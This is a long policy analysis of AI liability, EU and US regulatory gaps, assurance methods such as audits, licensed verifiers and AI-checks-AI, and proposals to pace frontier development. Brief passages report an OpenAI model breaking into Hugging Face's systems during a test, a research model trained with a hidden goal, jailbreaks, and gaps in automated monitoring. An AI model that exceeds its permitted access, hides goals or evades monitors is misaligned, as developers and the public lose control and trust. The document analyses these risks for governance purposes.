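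Suppose a bookkeeping firm pays £240 a year for a chatbot and relies on it to prepare a client's tax return. The chatbot misreads a rule, and the client has to pay £50,000 in penalties. The client has no contract with the developer, so it would naturally sue the firm. Even if the firm then proved that the developer was at fault, it would probably recover no more than the £240 it had paid. The firm must pay the rest itself, and its insurer may have excluded losses caused by AI. If the firm can't pay, or if its own terms limit what it owes, the client bears the loss.

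Courts have so far been unsympathetic to deployers that blame the software. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a discount fare, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and made the airline pay.

The liability cap is defensible. A developer can't see how thousands of customers use its model, and if it accepted unlimited liability on £20-a-month subscriptions, it would have to raise its prices steeply or refuse customers. Conventional software companies have used similar caps for decades. But the cap leaves most of the cost of a fault with the customer, such as a bookkeeper, who can't inspect or correct the model as the developer can. The customer can still check the output, and the arrangement works tolerably well where checking takes little effort.

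People who never chose to use the software are in a weaker position. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used screening software from Workday and was rejected every time. In 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination. Workday argued that it only supplied software and the employers made the decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly given it their traditional job of screening applicants.

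In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim. Workday had said in a court filing that employers using its software had rejected about 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated, and Workday denies that it did. If courts uphold the agent theory, a supplier could not avoid a discrimination claim just by citing its contract with the employer, because the applicant never signed it.

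Mobley's case also shows how slowly courts correct such a practice. More than two years passed between the lawsuit and the ruling that let others join, and employers could keep using the software during that time. Rejected applicants often do not know that software was involved or how it treated other people. Mobley suspected automation partly because one rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied.

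In September 2022 the European Commission tried to make such claims easier by proposing an AI Liability Directive. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, they could have presumed that a company's breach of duty caused the AI system's harmful output, leaving the company to prove otherwise. The proposal could have helped a rejected job applicant who could not examine the software. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect Parliament and the member states to agree, and withdrew it later that year.

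The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will cover some of the same harm. It applies to products that go on sale from 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. A person injured by a defective product can claim from its manufacturer without proving negligence. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume that there was a defect, or that it caused the harm, if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer remains responsible for faults introduced by its later updates and can't exclude its liability to the injured person by contract.

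This would help a patient injured by a faulty scan reader, but not the bookkeeper's client or Mobley. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to private property or data. It does not cover purely financial losses or discrimination, which are the most likely harms from AI in office work. Only individuals can claim under it, so a business that loses money because of a chatbot must still rely on its contract.

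### AI research before release

AI companies also automate their own research without needing permission, and most product rules do not cover this work. The AI Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on AI before the product reaches the market or enters service, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

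A company might use a new model for six months to write code, choose experiments and help train a successor. If it doesn't sell the model during this time, rules that depend on a sale don't apply. The EU AI Act's duties apply to the successor when it goes on sale, but by then the research that produced it is over. The Act also counts a company's own use of a system in the EU as putting it into service. This makes little difference here, because the leading developers do most of their research in the United States and AI research is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

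Requiring approval at release makes sense for most products, because they harm the public only after someone sells them. It also spares universities and small companies from seeking approval for every experiment. It works less well for AI agents, which can do harm while a company is still testing them, as an OpenAI model did when it entered Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Internal automation can also make the next model arrive sooner. METR could estimate this effect at Anthropic only because the company invited it in.

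California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, covers developers' internal use of their own models. It requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from that use and to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of those risks. The state receives more information than it would under the AI Act, but it has no independent check on that information because the developers write the summaries themselves.

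### Rules that spare existing systems

New rules often exempt systems already on the market. The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems take effect in December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI in other products. Under the amended Article 111, published on EUR-Lex, they apply to systems already on the market before those dates only if the systems' design changes significantly afterward.

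The exemption covers a product's type and model, not just the copies already sold. Under Recital 39, reprinted in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a developer that has lawfully sold or put into service at least one unit before the rules take effect can keep selling others of the same type and model without new duties or certification, as long as the design stays the same. A developer could sell software that ranks job applicants to one employer in November 2027 and to a thousand more in 2029 without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements. A competitor that launched similar software in January 2028 would have to meet all of them.

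Postponing the rules also enlarged the exempt group. Any stand-alone system that reaches the market during the extra sixteen months can qualify.

Developers now have a reason to launch before the deadline and to avoid large changes afterwards. Suppose a developer discovers in 2028 that its exempt hiring software treats older applicants unfairly, and that fixing this would require a significant redesign. The redesign would bring the software under the full rules, so the developer might prefer to leave the software as it is. Discrimination law would still apply, but a rejected applicant would have to discover the problem and bring a case.

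The exemption does not protect practices that the Act bans outright, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes them. Some public hospitals may benefit from that later deadline, while patients at private hospitals could remain without the Act's protection for as long as the scan reader's design stays the same. The revised Product Liability Directive has a similar gap, because products that went on sale before 9 December 2026 remain under the 1985 law.

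Legislators have good reasons to spare existing products. Companies designed them lawfully, and a hospital that suddenly lost its sepsis alert or scan reader might have no staff ready to do the work without it. This argument gets stronger the longer people have relied on a system, even if nobody tested it properly. A fixed end date, like the one for public authorities, would give hospitals and companies time to adapt without making the exemption permanent.

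The exemption may also matter less for AI than for machines that stay the same for twenty years. Developers update AI products often, and replacing the model inside one would probably count as a significant change. Retraining the same model on new data is a less clear case, and the developer will usually be the first to judge it. The exemption will probably last longest for older and simpler systems, such as a credit-scoring model that a bank has little reason to redesign.

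## Ways to make assurance faster, or AI development slower

If new rules arrived sooner, fewer products would escape them by launching early. Governments, insurers and AI companies have proposed several ways to speed up assurance, and some developers now also want to slow AI development. The table compares the main proposals.

| Proposal | Delay it would shorten | Likely saving | Cost in rigour | Tried? |
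|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU standards reform | Writing European standards | A third, by the Commission's estimate | Companies may rely on unfinished texts | Not yet law |
| Private standards such as AIUC-1 | Writing and revising standards | Possibly years | The author also sells insurance | Yes, since 2025 |
| Licensed private verifiers | Writing tests into law | Unknown | Verifiers may compete on leniency | Mostly as bills |
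| Expiring findings and monitoring | Noticing that a result is out of date | Large for common faults, small for rare ones | Low, if outsiders can see the data | In part |
| AI that tests AI | Running tests and reading the results | Weeks, in good cases | Both models may have the same blind spots | Yes, with mixed results |
| Delaying new models | None directly, but assessors gain time | Days or weeks so far | None | Briefly, by single companies |

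### Faster standards in Europe

In October 2026 the European Commission proposed a regulation to replace the EU's 2012 law on standards. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) writes that the old system has adapted poorly to fast-moving technologies, particularly software. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), the Commission expects its changes to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four.

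EN 18286, the first AI standard, took 38 months. If the reform had cut that time by the same third, the standard would have appeared around June 2025, still two months after the original deadline but more than a year before companies were due to comply with the AI Act's high-risk rules.

The proposal's firmer deadlines would probably save the least time. The AI committee has already missed its deadline twice, largely because it was trying to standardise methods that nobody had settled.

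Interim outputs look more useful. A company could use one to support its claim of conformity while the committee finished the full standard. EN 18286 went to public enquiry nine months before publication, so an interim version could have given companies those nine months to prepare for August 2026. However, they would have been following a text that outside critics had not yet examined. That risk is modest for record-keeping duties, because a company can add a missing log later. An interim accuracy test for AI that reads medical scans could do more damage, because hospitals might buy products that passed a flawed test.

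The Commission also wants more freedom to use technical specifications from outside the European standards bodies. This saves the most time where a suitable text already exists, but the Commission rejected its one candidate for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, because it dealt with the wrong kind of risk. Where no standard is available, the proposal clarifies when the Commission may fall back on common specifications, which it writes itself. Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) warns in *Common Specifications* that extending their use to more laws before the wider reform is ready could cause fragmentation and uncertainty. To write them, the Commission would also need mostly the same experts as the standards committees do.

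Other parts of the reform could slow the work down. Standards bodies would have to ensure that small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities can take part effectively, and would have to follow new transparency rules. Wider participation is worth having in standards that affect fundamental rights, but larger committees usually take longer to agree. Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) welcomes the aims but asks for stronger representation of small firms. In EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), the trade association SMEunited objects that the proposal could reduce small firms' role to supporting EU legislation.

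Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal. The AI standards that companies need by December 2027 are already in draft, so the reform will probably come too late to help with them.

### A standard whose author sells the insurance

AIUC, which certifies AI agents before insuring them, can change its standard, AIUC-1, without a vote by national bodies. The standard covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and societal impact, according to Schellman, an audit firm that works with AIUC. Testers put each agent through thousands of hostile scenarios derived from real incidents and repeat the tests every quarter, which would give a hospital recent evidence about how the agent behaves.

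Developers have a commercial reason to get their systems certified. AIUC's founder, Rune Kvist, told Fortune that certified systems could earn better insurance terms, much as cars with airbags do. Kvist thinks top-down regulation is hard to get right and says companies are already retreating from voluntary commitments.

Schellman gathers the audit evidence, but AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. Critics compare this arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers paid the agencies that gave their products inflated ratings. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on a bad certificate, because they insure the agents they certify.

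That sets AIUC apart from the rating agencies, but it protects customers only against losses that AIUC covers. If a policy excludes faults that start with the supplier of the underlying model, AIUC has little financial reason to test for them. The same is true of harm that never leads to a claim, such as an agent rejecting a good job applicant without anyone noticing.

Hartford Steam Boiler combined the same roles in the nineteenth century, and boiler makers across the country adopted its construction rules. But boiler explosions were obvious, so a lax rule soon cost the company money. AIUC launched in July 2025 and has had less than a year and a half to find out whether certified agents produce fewer claims. Publishing the test results, or letting another laboratory repeat some of the tests, would let customers judge sooner.

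### Licensed verifiers

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes that governments require AI companies to buy regulatory services from licensed private regulators. Legislators would set the outcome they wanted. The private regulators would choose the tests and compete to find better ways of achieving that outcome, and the government could take away the licence of any that failed.

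American state bills have kept the licences and the competition but made verification voluntary. California's SB 813 would have offered certified developers some protection in lawsuits, but did not pass in 2025. Fathom's *The Missing Layer* reports that bills to establish "independent verification organisations" have since advanced in Virginia and Connecticut, but does not say that either state has licensed a verifier.

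Fathom's Shana Mansbach explained the scheme to a panel in February 2026, as recorded in Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026). The government would name outcomes such as child safety, data privacy and controllability. If a developer's system passed a licensed verifier's tests, a court would assume the developer had taken proper care unless the other side showed otherwise (a rebuttable presumption). Mansbach also expects verified companies to find insurance and customers more easily.

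This could save a good deal of time, because a verifier could replace an outdated test without asking the legislature. Legislators would still have to decide how much harm to tolerate. If they only required a scan reader to be "safe", a verifier wouldn't know how many missed tumours to allow. Hiroki Hibuka, a law professor on the same panel, similarly argued that democratic debate should settle how many deaths from self-driving cars a society will accept, and whether to test the cars on a straight highway or in a complicated city.

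The legal reward is also controversial. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, arguing that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability. The state bills do not give complete protection, since an injured patient could still try to overturn the presumption. But the patient would need evidence about the system's design, which the developer holds.

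The most serious objection to competing verifiers is that developers will choose the most lenient one. Mansbach replies that competition would improve the tests and produce a "race to the top". She thinks certification by UL, an American product-safety company, has done this. But competition can only have that effect if buyers can tell a strict verifier from a lax one, and at present they can't. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation nonprofit Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that companies have no standardised way to vet an AI evaluator.

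The government could make up for this by checking the verifiers' work. Suppose it retests one in 20 verified products, chosen at random, and always recognises a faulty one. A verifier that passes ten faulty products a year then has about a 40 per cent chance of getting caught within the year. If losing its licence would ruin the business, that risk may be enough to keep it honest. But the government would need a reliable test of its own, and for general-purpose models it often lacks one. Licensed verifiers therefore look most promising for products like the scan reader, where a second laboratory can repeat the measurement.

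Cost would limit the scheme too. Girish Nadkarni, chief AI officer at the Mount Sinai health system in New York, told Fathom that hiring external auditors for every use of AI would be unworkable, but that outside audits could become close to standard for high-risk decisions.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested a single testing body instead, modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Frontier developers would fund it and volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Developers could not shop around for a lenient verifier, but Taylor (2026) objects in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that this puts the measurement inside the institutions being examined. Thirty days would also be short for some tests. One pharmacist working full-time could read only about a third of the 30,000 letters needed to show that dangerous doses are rarer than 1 in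 10,000.

Taylor, who helped set up the US government's AI testing centre, wants it to publish some of its tests and federal agencies to demand the results when they buy AI. The government has done this with encryption products since 1995, and Taylor credits the government's purchasing rules with creating a market for trustworthy ones. Agencies could start with a few contracts, without waiting for a licensing law. Taylor rejects the worry that published tests show attackers what to evade, pointing out that encryption methods are also public. That argument is weaker for AI, because a developer can train a model to do well on a published test without making it safer.

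### Audit findings that expire

Taylor compares current AI testing to a chip factory that inspects wafers only at the end of the production line, so it learns that a wafer has failed but not which step ruined it. Chip makers solved this by measuring at each step, and Taylor wants government evaluators to work alongside developers for the same reason.

Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for audits. Auditors would periodically review slow-changing matters, such as governance and safety culture, in detail. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and automatic monitoring would track what changes fastest, such as a model's behaviour and settings. If the developer of the hospital's chatbot replaced the underlying model, the finding about drug doses would lapse at once without affecting the finding about who handles complaints.

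Having audit findings lapse under stated conditions would cut the time a hospital spends relying on outdated evidence. It would not produce new evidence unless someone had a retest ready, as the FDA's change plans require. The hospital would also need to know what to do when a finding lapsed. If it had to switch off its chatbot immediately, the hospital and the developer would press auditors to write conditions so loose that findings seldom lapsed.

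Monitoring detects common faults faster than rare ones. Suppose the chatbot writes 1,000 letters a day and staff normally correct 2 per cent of them. If an update raised the share to 3 per cent, staff would correct about 60 letters in two days instead of 40, a difference too large to put down to chance. If the update instead doubled the rate of dangerous doses from 1 to 2 in 10,000 letters, the hospital would need about three months to see an equally clear difference (18 cases instead of 9), even if staff spotted every one. By then the developer might have updated the model again.

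An audit that relies only on a developer's alerts would be incomplete, because the developer's monitoring can miss harm that the victim sees immediately. According to Taylor, Hugging Face noticed and stopped the July 2026 break-in by an OpenAI model, and OpenAI traced it to one of its own tests five days later.

### AI systems that test other AI systems

Human testing is getting slower as safeguards improve. Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the *International AI Safety Report*, told the February panel that at the start of 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute could find a universal jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards that works on many topics) within minutes, but that the latest models took seven to ten hours. This makes it more expensive to repeat the test after every update.

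AI can do some assurance work, and hospitals already use it for this. Nadkarni says Mount Sinai uses AI models to evaluate other models' output, along with human approval and measured error rates. Nadkarni still worries about "the first time or the one time that you're wrong".

Experiments have had mixed results. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic asked AI agents to investigate a model that its researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. A single agent found the goal in 13 per cent of attempts. When another agent combined the findings of many investigations, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. Such agents could help an assessor, but a failed search would not prove that a model was safe. Automated monitoring has gaps too, as METR and Redwood Research found at OpenAI in 2026.

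An AI checker could save a great deal of time on the hospital's letters. Suppose a pharmacist reads 299 of the chatbot's letters and finds no dangerous dose, so the error rate is below 1 in 100 with 95 per cent confidence. The assessor then plants dangerous doses in another 299 letters, and the checker catches them all, so its miss rate is also below 1 in 100. Multiplying the two rates suggests that fewer than 1 letter in 10,000 would reach a patient with a dangerous dose. The pharmacist reads for about five hours instead of 500, although confidence in the combined result is only about 90 per cent.

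The multiplication is valid only if the checker catches the chatbot's real mistakes as reliably as the planted ones. If developers trained both models on similar data, both may make the same error about a drug. The chatbot would then write the wrong dose and the checker would approve it. If the checker missed half of the real mistakes, up to 50 letters in 10,000 could get through with a mistake.

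There is good evidence that models make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), found that two models that both answered a question wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on one set of questions. Random picks among three wrong options would have matched only a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

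Relying on one model to check a similar one is therefore circular. To find out whether the checker recognises the chatbot's real mistakes, the assessor needs the right answers from another source. If that source is a third model, it needs checking too. Assessors can avoid this problem by using a different kind of evidence. A pharmacist can read a random sample of the letters the checker approved, and a conventional program can compare each dose with the hospital's list of permitted doses. These checks are imperfect, but they are unlikely to repeat the chatbot's errors. Assessors have fewer such checks for whether a model would deceive its developer.

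### Proposals to slow development

OpenAI paused its model training after the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that developers might have to pace AI "to give ourselves enough time for society to harden". The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers, including Amodei, asked the US government that July to support an international effort to pace AI development. Pacing means controlling when developers build AI above a specified capability level, according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*.

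Anthropic has since delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the main purpose was to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend), and that no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which he calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

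As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, so 14 days might be enough for one such measurement, but would be far too short for an assessment like the eleven-week one METR carried out at Anthropic in the autumn.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, less than 3 per cent of the time METR's horizon takes to double. Nobody can directly check an estimate from a model of the future, but a small figure is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its rivals have not stopped.

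Outside assessors also need advance notice of a slowdown to make use of it. A six-week delay announced after it has begun gives them little chance to plan. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", and that companies should use the extra time to put serious preventive controls in place.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation to apply such steps generally. The legislation would require risk assessments, testing, auditing, and employee-level access for evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from taking over the whole process of improving itself, and provide for pacing the frontier. Mowshowitz supports much of this but considers Anthropic's own safety standard woefully inadequate, and thinks a company that races to set an example also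 makes its rivals race.

### Limits on capability

On the day Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limit would rise over time, but only after developers showed that their safeguards were adequate. In principle this is better for assurance than a fixed delay, because developers would have to wait until they had the evidence, however long that took.

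The limit needs a measure of capability, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* words that actually come next in a text, then

*perplexity* = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, while one that gave each a probability of one in five would score 5, and lower is better. Calculating perplexity takes little computing time and, unlike METR's tasks, doesn't require timing people at work.

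Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on it would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. This can make a model much better at programming without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a developer could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

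Kaplan's objection is a convincing argument against using perplexity as the only measure. A combination of measures would be harder to game, though developers would have to agree on how to weigh them. With any measure, somebody must still decide which safeguards are adequate, and the tests for that are among those that assessors lack.

### How long a pause would have to last

A single delay of six weeks would barely help a standards committee, even if every developer joined in and all capabilities stopped improving during it. At the current rate, METR's time horizon would double about 10.6 times in the 38 months that EN 18286 took, and the delay would reduce that to about 10.2. Halving the speed of progress for the whole period would reduce it to 5.3, but no developer has offered to slow down that much for that long.

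A pause could more easily achieve the smaller aim of leaving time to assess each major release. Eleven weeks before each release would be long enough for an assessment like METR's, if the assessors were ready to start. But if governments and companies did not use the pause to train more assessors and build better tests, the same shortage would return with the next model. Similarly, the EU's sixteen-month postponement of its high-risk rules will help only if the standards and authorities are ready by the end of it.

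The leading developers would also have to stop together. Fudan University, summarising one proposal for a pause, explains that a company that stopped alone would fall behind its competitors without achieving its safety aims. Anthropic has suggested a global mechanism loosely modelled on treaties over nuclear missiles. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic thinks a pause would hold only if there were a credible way to show that developers had slowed. Proving that nobody is secretly training a model would take something close to the highest of Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels, which is not yet feasible. Verification would therefore have to improve before a strict pause could provide time to develop it further.

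Amodei considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. A pause would cause deaths if it held back a better sepsis alert or a safer driverless car, though developers could exempt narrow products like these from a limit on frontier models. Some opponents suspect the companies of seeking rules that would protect them from competitors, and point out that the companies could slow down without asking the federal government. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that Amodei probably wants to keep going at full speed.

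China is the hardest problem for supporters of a pause. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so if American companies alone paused for two or three years, they could lose their whole lead. An eleven-week pause would use up roughly a fifth to two-fifths of it.

Delaying new models would also keep the current ones in use for longer. The hospital would still be sending patients letters written by a chatbot that nobody had tested properly on drug doses. But a pharmacist who started reading 30,000 of those letters might finish before the developer replaced the model.
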